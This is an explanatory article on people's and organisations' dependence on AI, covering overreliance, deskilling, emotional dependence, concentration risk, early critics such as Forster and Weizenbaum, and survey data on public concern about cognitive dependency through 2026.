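# Public concern about dependence on AI, and what dependence means for safety

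## What dependence on AI means

A person, an organisation or a society depends on artificial intelligence (AI) when it uses AI for some purpose and could not stop without serious harm or difficulty. Stopping may be hard because skills have faded, the staff who used to do the work have left, alternatives have disappeared, or the habit is hard to break. Concern now centres on large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to write, answer questions and carry out tasks, and on the chatbots through which most people use them, such as ChatGPT.

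An accounts office might use an AI system to draft its monthly reports. At first, an accountant checks every draft against the ledger, corrects it and signs it. The office relies on AI, in the sense that it uses an AI system's output to do something. Its reliance is justified because drafting takes minutes rather than hours and a competent person catches the mistakes. A year later, the drafts have been good for months, and the accountant, who is always busy at the end of the month, signs them without looking. This is overreliance, the acceptance of output that someone should have checked or rejected. The office could still stop using AI, because the accountant can write the reports. It becomes dependent on AI when the accountant retires and it hires nobody else who can do the job. To end its reliance, the office would then have to recruit or train someone, or pay another firm, and its clients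 would have to wait in the meantime.

Overreliance and dependence need not develop in this order, or together. An office that has lost its last report-writer but pays an outside auditor to test every report is dependent on AI but does not overrely on it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction. It treats overreliance as a failure of judgement in a particular instance, as when lawyers filed a court brief that cited six cases a language model had invented. It uses "overdependence" for a lasting pattern in which people substitute AI for their own judgement and learning. According to the paper, either can occur without the other, and each can contribute to the other. In the accounts office, for example, someone who no longer writes reports gradually forgets what a wrong one looks like, and so checks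 badly or not at all.

Researchers use the term "appropriate reliance" for the ideal, in which a person accepts AI output when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. Rejecting correct advice is also a failure, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, calls under-reliance. For example, an accountant who dismisses a correct warning that an invoice was paid twice loses money. The review counts over-reliance only when the user accepts incorrect advice. Microsoft's guidance for its Copilot assistant, quoted in *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies respond to AI risks, also ties over-reliance to incorrect or incomplete output. This definition suits experiments, because the experimenter knows the right answers. But if the accountant accepts twelve reports without reading them and they happen to be correct, the definition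 does not count that as over-reliance, even though the accountant had no way of knowing they were correct.

A model's work is worth checking when the chance of an error, multiplied by the loss the error would cause, exceeds the cost of the check. Suppose one draft in 200 contains a mistake that would cost an office £20,000, and a reliable check costs £40 of an accountant's time. The expected loss per unchecked draft is £100, so checking is worthwhile. If a better model makes the mistake once in 1,000 drafts, the expected loss falls to £20 and checking is no longer worthwhile. An office can therefore have a good reason to skip checks every month and still become dependent on the model, because the calculation leaves out the skill the accountant gradually loses by not checking.

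### What happens to people's skills and habits

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's advice over other evidence, or to dismiss other evidence because the system gave no warning. For example, a clerk may ignore a bank statement that does not match the ledger because the screen shows no warning. Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task to a tool or another person, as when someone writes a shopping list instead of memorizing it. Most offloading does no harm.

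Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of practice, or the failure to acquire it. A trainee who joins an accounts office after AI has taken over the drafting, for example, never learns to do it. Deskilling also tends to affect skills that people still need, because, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983, automation takes away practice in the tasks that people must perform when it fails.

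One objection to concern about dependence on AI is that pocket calculators made people slower at mental arithmetic and hardly anyone minds. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that such narrow deskilling is of less concern, because calculators are highly reliable, the lost skill is well defined and errors seldom do much harm. They think language models differ in two respects. The models are not yet reliably correct across the things people use them for, and they affect abilities such as writing and critical reasoning, on which many other abilities depend. Only the first of these concerns weakens as models improve. The second is a prediction about how skills depend on one another, and only evidence from people who have used AI for some time can settle it. A company can also change or withdraw a chatbot overnight, whereas a calculator keeps working for years.

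Emotional dependence means needing a chatbot for comfort or company so much that it harms the person or displaces other relationships. Unlike an office's accounts, a comforting conversation can't be checked against records, so a more accurate model would not solve the problem and might make it worse.

### A person, an organisation, a society

An individual who depends on AI risks losing an ability or a relationship. If the AI stopped working, a bookkeeper who had always drafted with it would struggle to write alone, and a lonely user might lose their only evening company. If the AI instead made a mistake, such as giving bad advice about tax or a medicine, someone who had stopped practising the relevant skill would be the least able to notice.

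An organisation can depend on AI even when every employee keeps their skills. Suppose each accountant in an office can still write ten reports a month without AI, but the office has used AI to grow from thirty clients to three hundred. It could not serve all of them without the AI. The office needs a fallback, meaning a tested way to carry on when an AI service is unavailable or untrustworthy. A manual procedure that no one has run for five years may not work when it is needed. An outage is easy to notice, but an AI system that begins to misclassify one kind of expense may produce tidy reports for months, and the office may not learn of the error until the tax authority finds it.

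When a whole society depends on AI, the same weaknesses add up and some new ones appear. Thousands of accounts offices, the banks that lend on the strength of their reports and the authority that taxes them may all use models from the same two or three companies. Concentration risk is the danger that arises when many users depend on a few suppliers. It can lead to common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several systems that people thought were independent. If an office and its auditor use software that runs on the same model, both may miss the same mistake, and people will trust the accounts more because the two agree. Fallbacks that would work for one office can also fail when many offices need them at once. An office that plans to hire temporary accountants during an outage will have to compete for them with every other office. Ibrahim and colleagues raise this concern about infrastructure,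 healthcare and public safety, where many institutions may buy the same system and share its flaws.

People might lose influence over society even if AI systems work without outages or errors. The gradual disempowerment hypothesis is that this happens step by step as AI replaces people in society's institutions. An anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgements, described a process of this kind, in which overreliance "evolves silently and becomes self-reinforcing" and is then extremely difficult to reverse. This is one expert's opinion about the future, and nobody has yet measured such a process from beginning to end.

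### How much people use AI

Many people use chatbots in their private lives. OpenAI says ChatGPT, its chatbot, has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item of 3 December 2026. In February the company had reported 900 million. *Americans and AI 2026*, by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) for the Pew Research Center, surveyed 5,119 US adults that same month. About half used chatbots and about a quarter did so daily, including 4% who used them almost constantly. One in ten turned to them for emotional support.

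*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a higher figure from an Elon University poll in May: 65% of US adults had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. Pew and Elon worded their questions differently, so the gap between their figures does not measure three months' growth in use. People also bring serious matters to these systems. In the Elon poll, 49% of users said a model had played a part in managing a medical condition, and 29% said the same of a major financial decision.

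Most workers in the United States still don't use AI regularly in their jobs. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* tracker for August 2026 found that 53% of employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily. In the technology industry, 44% use it daily. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) drew on a survey of 38,375 adults that summer and found that 45% of workers used AI for work at least monthly.

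Estimates for businesses vary more, largely because researchers survey different firms and ask different questions. The US Census Bureau asks employers of all sizes, including those with one to four staff, about the previous two weeks. Its latest figure is that 25.0% of establishments use AI, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported on 4 December in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the Bureau's six most recent surveys and found that the share among firms with 250 or more employees had reached 40.7% by October. Older Census figures are far lower, mainly because the Bureau asked only about AI in "producing goods or services" until November 2025, when it began asking about AI in any business function. The form changed again on 19 October 2026, when an executive order required the Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence"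 with "Super Intelligence", and nobody yet knows how that affects the answers. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of the firms were using AI.

These figures show how many people use AI and how often, but they don't measure dependence, which is about what would happen if people stopped. An accountant who asks a chatbot to polish twenty emails a day is a heavy user but could easily stop. An office that uses AI only once a year, for a tax return that nobody on the staff can prepare, is dependent on it even though its use would barely show up in a survey of frequency.

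Figures on the depth of use come a little closer to measuring dependence, and they suggest that AI still played a limited role in ordinary workplaces. The GenAI Adoption Tracker, a US survey series, estimates that generative AI accounted for 6.3% of all work hours in May 2026 (Nordqvist, 2026, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*). That is about two and a half hours of a forty-hour week, averaged over users and non-users. The executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten saw no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study of Census data, found that 57% of American firms that had adopted AI by the winter of 2025–26 used it in three or fewer business functions. Gallup found in May that 65% of employees in organisations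 with AI said it had made them more productive, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work was done in their organisation.

Averages can hide a dependent minority, however. In the survey by Lazer and colleagues, 9% of workers said that AI saved them eight hours a week or more, and this group accounted for over half of all the hours saved. If any workers depend on AI, they are more likely to be in this group than among the 55% who do not use AI regularly. Even for this group, hours saved don't measure whether people have kept their skills. Finding that out requires observing what they can do without AI, either in an experiment or when it becomes unavailable by accident.

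### Forster, Wiener and Weizenbaum

Worry about depending on machines is much older than chatbots. In 1909 the English novelist E. M. Forster published "The Machine Stops", a short story in which humanity lives underground, each person alone in a small room, and a vast Machine supplies food, air, music and conversation. Forster's fear was about repair. When the part that mends the Machine begins to fail, people complain for a while and then get used to bad air and spoiled music. No living person understands the Machine as a whole, and nearly everyone dies when it stops.

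In a 1960 essay on the consequences of automation, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, granted that people might in principle understand any machine they built, but worried that they might not understand it in time. A machine that acts much faster than its owners can think may do damage before anyone sees that it is pursuing the wrong purpose, and switching it off then does little good. On this view, keeping a human in charge of a machine helps only if the human can keep up with it.

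In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements back into questions. His secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. The episode disturbed him, and in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that people should not hand over to computers decisions that call for human judgement and compassion, however well the machines perform. He also feared that an institution could build a computer so thoroughly into its work that removing it would wreck the institution, without ever deciding to become that dependent.

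All three writers were concerned with what happens to people's ability to step in, which is the first of two questions that dependence raises for safety. AI systems sometimes give wrong answers, pursue the wrong goals or go offline, and the question is whether dependence makes these failures harder to notice, correct or survive. In an office that depends on AI to write its reports, noticing a failure takes someone who can still recognise a bad report, correcting it takes someone who can write a good one, and surviving it takes a fallback that works. The office may lack all of these, but it may also make fewer errors than it did when tired people wrote every report by hand, and a fair answer has to consider both effects.

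Many people tell pollsters that they worry about AI. One worry is that it will make people unable to think for themselves, which pollsters call cognitive dependency. These worries could protect people if they led users to check AI's answers, employers to keep training accountants, and regulators to require fallbacks. They could also lead people to refuse tools that would have helped them, or they could change nothing as people use AI more and more.

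## What opinion polls show about public concern

Americans are more concerned about AI than they were in 2021, and almost all of the increase came between the end of 2022 and the summer of 2023. It is harder to say whether they have grown more concerned about dependence, because no poll described below has tracked that worry from one year to the next. About half say they worry about dependence when a pollster includes it in a list, but far fewer bring it up themselves.

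### General concern since 2021

Pew Research Center has asked US adults six times whether AI's growing place in everyday life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the latest results, from a survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026. The last two columns show the share of each of two age groups that was more concerned than excited.

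| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Ages 18–29, more concerned | Ages 50–64, more concerned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 31% | 41% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 29% | 43% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 42% | 59% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 39% | 56% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% | 52% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 55% | 47% |

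Concern jumped 14 points in about eight months and has since moved by no more than two points, which is close to the margin of error. Most of the rise was matched by a ten-point fall in the share who felt equally concerned and excited. The timing fits the arrival of chatbots, since OpenAI had released ChatGPT two weeks before the December 2022 survey, but Pew's question did not cover people's reasons. A change of wording cannot explain the jump, because only the 2021 version of the question differed, describing AI as computer programs that learn tasks such as recognising speech (Pew Research Center, 2026).

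Overall concern has been flat since 2023, but it has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 among people aged 50 to 64. Samples of a single age group are small and have wider margins of error, but the older group's figure has dropped in every survey since 2023, which would rarely happen by chance. Overall concern stayed flat while chatbot use grew over roughly the same period. Gottfried and colleagues report that use rose from a third of adults to about half, though Pew changed its question about use in between.

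In a separate series, Gallup and Bentley University ask people whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share choosing "more harm" fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Concern began rising earlier among adults under 30, with 27% choosing "more harm" in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, but stayed above its 2023 and 2024 levels.

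Pew and Gallup both found the public about as negative about AI in 2026 as in 2023. In the years between, Gallup recorded a marked improvement and Pew almost none. Their questions may measure different attitudes, since someone can stay uneasy about AI while judging that its harms and benefits are about equal.

The dip in Gallup's series matters for polls that began in 2025, because a low starting point makes any later rise look larger. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 55% of 1,397 adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% eleven months earlier. For education, the figure rose from 54% to 64%. Some of the increase may be a return to earlier opinion. Some of the daily-life increase also came from people making up their minds, as the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11% while the share expecting more good than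 harm fell by only four points. Quinnipiac reports no middle answer, so a respondent who expects equal harm and good has to pick a side or decline to answer.

Anger has grown more clearly than worry. Rutgers University's National AI Opinion Monitor surveyed 5,154 adults in the summer of 2026. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 30% feel angry about AI, up from 19% in late 2024, and half feel worried. Overall confidence in AI to act in the public interest hardly changed, at 46%. Rutgers' estimates of the level of worry deserve less trust than Pew's because Rutgers recruited online volunteers and weighted their answers to match the population, while Pew draws its panel from random addresses.

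Other polls from 2026 show that the public is uneasy about AI, but that this unease is not growing month by month. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, described in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), 64% said AI was developing too fast. Gottfried and colleagues found 63% in February, though their poll also offered "not sure" as an answer.

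The best evidence on short-term change comes from re-interviewing the same people. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026) covers 1,241 adults surveyed in late winter and again in summer. The share expecting AI to affect the United States negatively over ten years went from 42% to 39%, a difference small enough to be chance. Opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61% over the same period, so the survey could detect a real shift in opinion, but it found none in people's general outlook on AI.

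Expectations about jobs have worsened in every poll series that covered them. The share of adults who think AI will mean fewer jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026 in Pew's surveys, from 73% to 79% in one year in Gallup's, and from 56% to 70% in Quinnipiac's. Fear for one's own job is less common but has also risen. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) shows that 24% of employed adults were very or somewhat concerned in 2023 that AI might make their jobs obsolete, compared with 21% in 2025 and 30% in 2026. Jobs are the best-documented reason for any growth in concern about AI over the past two years, so a rise in general concern is poor evidence that people worry more about dependence.

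### Countries outside the United States

The pollster Ipsos asks people in about 30 countries whether products and services that use AI make them nervous. The share who agreed rose from 39% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, then was 50% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026*. Pew's American figures also jumped once and then levelled off. Ipsos has changed its list of countries over time, so movements of two or three points mean little. Its 2025 survey took place in the spring, too early to show whether other countries followed the 2026 turn in American opinion.

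Both nervousness and optimism about AI have grown abroad. The share of people who say AI products have more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. Nervousness rose most in India, by 14 points in a year, and excitement there also rose slightly. People in North America and Europe tend to be more nervous than excited. Excitement is highest in China and Indonesia, where fewer than half of people are nervous. These figures don't separate concern about dependence from other reasons for nervousness, such as scams or lost jobs.

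### How many people worry about dependence

The largest survey to ask about dependence directly is the Anthropic Public Record. For it, YouGov, a polling firm, questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over from its online panel between 1 November and 11 December 2025. Only three of 20 possible harms from AI worried a majority: job loss (64%), cognitive dependency (56%) and misinformation (52%) (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic had also found job loss and dependency among the most common fears in its interviews with 81,000 users of its chatbot, Claude.

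Respondents marked each harm that concerned them personally, then rated their worry about it on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted anyone who chose one of the top four points, from "somewhat worried" up, as worried. The 56% therefore includes people who were mildly uneasy as well as people who were very worried.

The share of people reported as worried can depend heavily on how much concern a pollster requires before counting them. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam et al., 2025) reports a Pew survey of 5,023 US adults in June 2025. It asked how concerned they were that AI would make people worse at doing things on their own. 51% were extremely or very concerned, and another 31% were somewhat concerned. If Pew had used a rule like Anthropic's, it could have reported that 82% of Americans worry about losing abilities to AI. Anthropic's own figure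 of 56% would be smaller under a stricter rule.

Anthropic sells AI, so it has a commercial interest in how the public understands dependence. However, YouGov did the fieldwork, and Anthropic published results that reflect badly on its industry. Only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed. The sample is also very large, with a national margin of error of 0.6 points, but a large sample does not correct for the wording of a question. Anthropic also chose what to count as worry and how to interpret it. Its main interpretation is of another question, which asked what would happen if AI vanished.

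### Who would be disrupted if AI disappeared

Anthropic asked respondents how much disruption they would feel if AI became unavailable tomorrow. Roughly a fifth of those who worried about dependency said they would feel significant disruption, compared with roughly a third of those who did not worry. Anthropic concluded that cognitive dependency is so far "a mostly anticipatory fear".

Of every 100 respondents, 56 worry about dependency, and a fifth of them, about 11 people, would feel significant disruption. The other 44 do not worry, but a third of them, about 15 people, would also feel significant disruption. So about 26 people in 100 would feel it, and 15 of those 26, or 57%, are unworried. Anthropic gives only rough fractions, so this majority could be smaller. If the true figures were 22% and 30%, the groups would be almost equal, with about 12 worried and 13 unworried people.

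One reason worried people report less disruption from losing AI is that they use it less. Among Americans who use AI daily at work, 46% worry about dependency, compared with 62% of those who never use it at work. People who never use AI would lose little if it disappeared, whatever they think about dependence. The worried group includes more of these people, so it would report less disruption even if worry itself made no difference.

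Suppose, as a made-up example, that 30% of people use AI heavily and 70% hardly use it, and that 46% of the heavy users and 62% of the others are worried, the rates Anthropic found. Suppose also that losing AI would significantly disrupt 60% of the heavy users and 10% of the others, whether or not they worry. Heavy users would then make up 24% of the worried and 38% of the unworried, and losing AI would significantly disrupt about 22% of the worried and 29% of the unworried. On these assumptions, the difference in use would produce a gap of seven points, roughly half the real gap of about 13.

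The rest could come from differences in use that two categories can't capture, since the heaviest users may also worry the least. It could also come from temperament. Anthropic found that people who use AI every day both at work and at home worry less about every harm on the list, and attributed this largely to the outlook of early adopters. Or people may find it uncomfortable to worry about a tool they need. To separate these explanations, a pollster would have to compare worried and unworried people who use AI equally often for similar tasks.

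People who use AI more are not always less worried about it. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily users were worried, almost the same share as in the public as a whole. Most of Gallup's workforce surveys since 2023 have found that frequent users are more likely than other workers to fear losing their jobs to AI, by as much as 6.7 percentage points in 2024. But when Anthropic asked about job loss in general, 54% of people who used AI daily at work were worried, compared with 70% of people who did not use AI. People who see AI do part of their work each day may fear for their own jobs but think the wider alarm is overdone.

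The disruption question comes closest of those here to measuring how hard it would be to stop using AI, but it relies on people's expectations. An accountant who would spend an irritating week redoing reports by hand might call that significant disruption and still have every skill the job requires. Another might expect no trouble because they haven't tried to write a report without AI for a year and don't realize they've forgotten how.

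About 15% of people expect significant disruption but do not worry about dependency. If worry is what prompts people to practise a skill or arrange a fallback, this group needs precautions most urgently but is the least motivated to take them. Many of those who do worry may be worried about other people. Educators were the second most worried occupation, after people in arts and design, and a teacher can worry about pupils' dependence without using a chatbot.

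### What people say without a list

People report concern about dependence on AI much more often when a poll gives them a list of worries than when it asks an open question. A list reminds them of worries they might not have thought of, and ticking a box takes little effort, while answers to an open question include only what comes to mind.

Between April and August 2025, the polling firm Civiqs asked Americans to say in their own words how AI is unsafe, and sorted each answer under the one concern the person expressed most strongly. In Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), "dependence and loss of critical thinking" came fourth with 11%, behind misinformation and mistakes (21%), malicious use (14%) and lack of control and regulation (12%). Job displacement came fifth with 9%. One respondent wrote that people "need to learn critical thinking skills" rather than have computers tell them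 what to do. Others in the dependence category worried about chatbots replacing conversation and friendship, so the category also covers emotional dependence.

Dependence ranked above job loss in this poll and below it in Anthropic's. The difference probably comes from the question, since many people who fear for their jobs would not call AI "unsafe" for that reason. The 11% figure also understates how many people mentioned dependence, because each answer was counted only under its main concern. For example, an answer mainly about false information that added a line about lazy thinking did not count towards dependence.

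Kennedy and colleagues used a less restrictive method. They asked the 57% of adults who rated AI's risks to society as high or very high to explain why, and counted every reason each person gave. The most common reason, given by 27%, was the erosion of human abilities and connections, including people becoming lazy or less able to think. Another 18% mentioned harm to accurate information, and 17% mentioned loss of control over AI. Because the question went only to people who saw high risks, the 27% equals about 15% of all adults.

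Between a tenth and a sixth of Americans raised something like dependence without prompting in 2025. When asked directly, about half agreed that it worried them. The worry is common, but for most people it isn't the first thing that AI brings to mind.

Kennedy and colleagues also asked what AI would do to four particular abilities across society:

| Ability | AI will make people worse | AI will make people better |
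| --- | --- | --- |
| Thinking creatively | 53% | 16% |
| Forming meaningful relationships | 50% | 5% |
| Making difficult decisions | 40% | 19% |
| Solving problems | 38% | 29% |

Between 16% and 20% of respondents were unsure about each ability. Respondents were most pessimistic about creativity and relationships and least pessimistic about problem-solving, where a chatbot's help is easiest to see. Younger adults were more pessimistic than older ones, and 61% of those under 30 expected people to become less creative, compared with 42% of those aged 65 and over. When Kennedy and colleagues asked about the opposite danger, that people would be too reluctant to use AI and so miss chances to improve their lives, only 21% were highly concerned.

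People are much more positive about how chatbots affect them personally. Eight months later, Gottfried and colleagues found that 21% of adults thought chatbots helped their own creativity and 11% thought chatbots hurt it. For productivity, the figures were 30% and 5%. About half of adults do not use chatbots, so about four in ten users reported a benefit to their creativity and two in ten reported a harm. But adults under 30 are as likely to say that chatbots hurt their creativity as to say that chatbots help it, according to Pew Research Center's *Unlike older Americans, adults under 30 are just as likely to think* (2026).

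At least two things could explain why people worry more about AI's effect on others than on themselves. Those who expect AI to dull the mind may avoid chatbots, so the people left to describe their own use are satisfied with it. Or users may miss a decline in themselves that they expect in others. Quinnipiac found a similar gap in views about work, where 70% expect fewer jobs but only 30% of employed people are concerned about their own. Opinion polls can't show which explanation is right, because a person who has lost some skill may be unable to tell.

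In the Annenberg survey in the summer of 2026, 40% of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on education and skill development over the next ten years, while 29% expected a positive effect. Heavy users were more optimistic, with 44% expecting a positive effect and 31% a negative one. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 49% expected a negative effect and 14% a positive one.

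### Do workers fear dependence more than losing their jobs?

In August 2026 several news outlets reported that American workers fear depending on AI more than they fear losing their jobs to it. The claim comes from a press release, Acceleration Community of Companies' *ACC Intelligence Research Finds Workers Fear AI Dependency More Than Job Replacement* (2026). ACC is a network of marketing and communications agencies whose clients include Google and Meta, and it published the research itself. DKC Analytics, which has the same head as ACC's intelligence division, surveyed 1,000 full-time workers on a single day in May through Pollfish, an online survey platform.

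Seventy-four percent of workers said they were more concerned about becoming too dependent on AI than about falling behind in adopting it. Job loss was not one of the two options. Someone very afraid of losing their job and only slightly worried about dependence would still be counted in the 74% if they had no fear of adopting AI too slowly. So could someone with almost no worries who had to choose between the two. The figure therefore cannot show how many workers fear dependence, or whether they fear it more than unemployment.

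The mistake began with ACC's headline. HCAMag, a trade magazine for human resources managers, repeated it in the headline *Many workers fear AI dependency more than job loss*, although the article's opening paragraph gave the correct comparison. Tarre (2026), *US workers fear AI dependence more than job losses*, made the mistake in both the headline and the text. A second HCAMag article, *There's a new 'dominant anxiety' rising from AI use*, described the choice accurately. ACC's release also says that workers "increasingly fear" dependence, but a survey done once cannot show an increase.

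The poll's figures on time saved are another reason to treat it with caution. Its AI users estimated that AI saves them 15 hours a week on average, but in the far larger survey by Lazer and colleagues, only 9% of workers reported saving eight or more. ACC's respondents were either very unusual workers or careless with their answers. The finding that 66% worry about AI eroding their writing skills is based on a direct question, but it comes from the same respondents.

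One poll asked about both skills and jobs. Resume Now, a company that sells an AI tool for writing CVs, surveyed more than 1,000 employed Americans for a report covered in Georgia CEO's *63% of Workers Say AI Will Make the Workplace Feel Less Human* (2026). When asked about the biggest issues for the workforce in 2026, 57% named AI reducing human skills and 49% named job displacement. But when asked about their own biggest fear, more workers chose job loss (29%) than anything else, including privacy and critical thinking.

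A university survey suggests that workers often worry about dependence when they think about their own use of AI. Henley Business School's *New survey finds AI acceptance on the rise but workers remain overwhelmed* (2026) reports that 42% of workers worried about becoming overly dependent on AI, 35% about losing critical skills and 28% about spotting inaccuracies. These were the top three concerns about *using* AI, a topic that leads people to think more about habits and mistakes than about losing their jobs.

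### Tracking dependence over time

None of these results shows whether worry about dependence has grown. Pew asks about AI in general in its series of six surveys, and Gallup and Quinnipiac repeat questions about harm, jobs and trust. Quinnipiac's question about education is more relevant. The share of the public who expected AI to harm education rose by ten percentage points from 2025 to 2026, but people may have been thinking of cheating or cuts to teaching jobs.

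Anthropic calls its survey a baseline and plans to repeat it regularly. A second round with the same wording and the same rule for counting worry would give the first direct measure of change among the polls described here. Repeating the disruption question too would make the results more useful, because worry and actual need may not change together. For example, if chatbot use keeps spreading, the number of people who would struggle without AI could double while the share who worry stays at 56%.

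### What people want done

Most Americans want more regulation of AI than there is now. In the Anthropic survey, 71% said the government should be involved in developing and regulating AI, including 79% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% said the government is not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% in 2025. In the Annenberg survey, 68% said the government had done too little and 8% said it had done too much. Rutgers asked people to choose between strict regulation because of AI's risks and minimal regulation to promote innovation, and 59% chose strict regulation while 25% chose minimal.

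Support for government involvement is not much weaker among heavy users. In Anthropic's survey, 74% of people who use AI daily for both work and personal life wanted the government involved, and 63% of heavy users in Annenberg's survey said it had done too little. The unworried people who would miss AI most may therefore support rules that protect them, even if they take few precautions themselves.

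Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in their government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. The AI Index reports that 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed. The average was 54%, and the share in Singapore was 81%.

The specific measures people ask for have more to do with accountability and human control than with dependence. When Anthropic asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 47% included legal liability for AI companies in their top three choices, and 44% included prioritizing safety over growth. Privacy and child safety were the only areas in which a majority wanted government to play more than a minimal role. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control,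 and a similar share said the same about protecting workers.

People also want humans to make the final decision in specific cases. Fewer than one in ten of Rutgers' respondents would let AI make the final decision without supervision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. About three-quarters wanted employers, companies and schools to disclose when they use AI to judge people. When Quinnipiac asked people to imagine that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, 81% still preferred a combination of the two, while 14% preferred a human alone and 3% the AI alone.

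However, a radiologist who no longer reads scans without AI could meet the demand of the 81% and still catch very few errors. The protections most relevant to dependence, such as regular practice without AI or a tested fallback, are not among the main demands these pollsters recorded.

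## What AI users say about their own dependence

Most people who describe their own use of AI say it has helped them. A minority also say they think less for themselves or rely on a chatbot too much. The largest collection of such accounts comes from Anthropic's interviews with 80,508 Claude users. Elon University's May 2026 poll covers fewer people but is more representative of Americans, and 39% of the chatbot users in it said they were growing overly dependent.

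### Anthropic's interviews with Claude users

Over one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by Claude. People in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* explains that the AI interviewer asked everyone the same main questions and adapted its follow-up questions to their answers. It asked what people would have AI do if they could wave a magic wand, whether AI had ever taken a step towards that, and how AI might develop in ways that went against their values. Interviews in an earlier trial with 1,250 professionals lasted 10 to 15 minutes each (Anthropic, 2025).

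Claude also sorted the transcripts into categories, and one person could raise several concerns. The most common was unreliable answers (27%), followed by jobs and the economy (22%) and loss of human autonomy (22%). "Cognitive atrophy", which covers fading skills, mental passivity and students who skip the learning, was fourth at 16%, close to the share of Americans who mention dependence when a pollster asks an open-ended question.

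The participants were all Claude users who chose to take part, and 81% of them said AI had already moved them towards what they wanted. In Elon's poll, only 9% of American adults had used Claude in the past week. Anyone who had given up AI because they disliked needing it would probably have missed the invitation, so the harms may be more common among all people who have used AI than among those who stayed and volunteered. The interviewer also asked about hopes before fears, and some people may have tired before they reached the fears. *What do you want from AI?*, in the newsletter Hybrid Horizons, reports from Anthropic's appendix that 97.6% of people gave a substantive answer about their hopes and 88.1% about their concerns.

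### Benefits and harms in the same person

Anthropic paired five benefits with five harms and counted how many people discussed each anywhere in the interview. It also separated people who spoke from experience and people who only expected the effect. The figures in the table are shares of all participants.

| Benefit | Mentioned it | Had seen it | Matching harm | Mentioned it | Had seen it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
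| Learning | 33% | 30% | Cognitive atrophy | 17% | 8% |
| Better decisions | 22% | 19% | Unreliability | 37% | 29% |
| Emotional support | 16% | 13% | Emotional dependence | 12% | 5% |
| Time saved | 50% | 37% | Illusory productivity | 18% | 17% |
| Economic empowerment | 28% | 19% | Economic displacement | 18% | 4% |

About nine in ten people who mentioned learning had experienced the benefit, while just under half of those who mentioned atrophy had seen it happen. These figures include what people noticed in others, so a teacher who saw pupils thinking less counts towards the 8% who had seen atrophy. The share who had noticed it in themselves must be smaller.

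Nearly everyone who complained of illusory productivity, where checking AI's work or meeting higher expectations uses up the time saved, had experienced it themselves. People can tell the same day that they lost an hour to checking, but skills fade over months, and they may not notice the loss until they need the skill. This could explain part of the difference between the two harms, though atrophy may also be rarer.

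More people mentioned unreliability than its matching benefit, which was true of no other harm. These reports partly reflect successful checking, because users who never check AI's answers notice few of its errors.

The closest link was between emotional support and emotional dependence. According to Anthropic, people who value emotional support from AI are three times as likely as participants in general to fear depending on it. Sixteen percent of participants mentioned support, 12% mentioned dependence and 22% mentioned at least one of the two, so about 6% mentioned both. Roughly 37% of those who valued support therefore also raised dependence, compared with 12% of all participants and about 7% of those who did not mention support.

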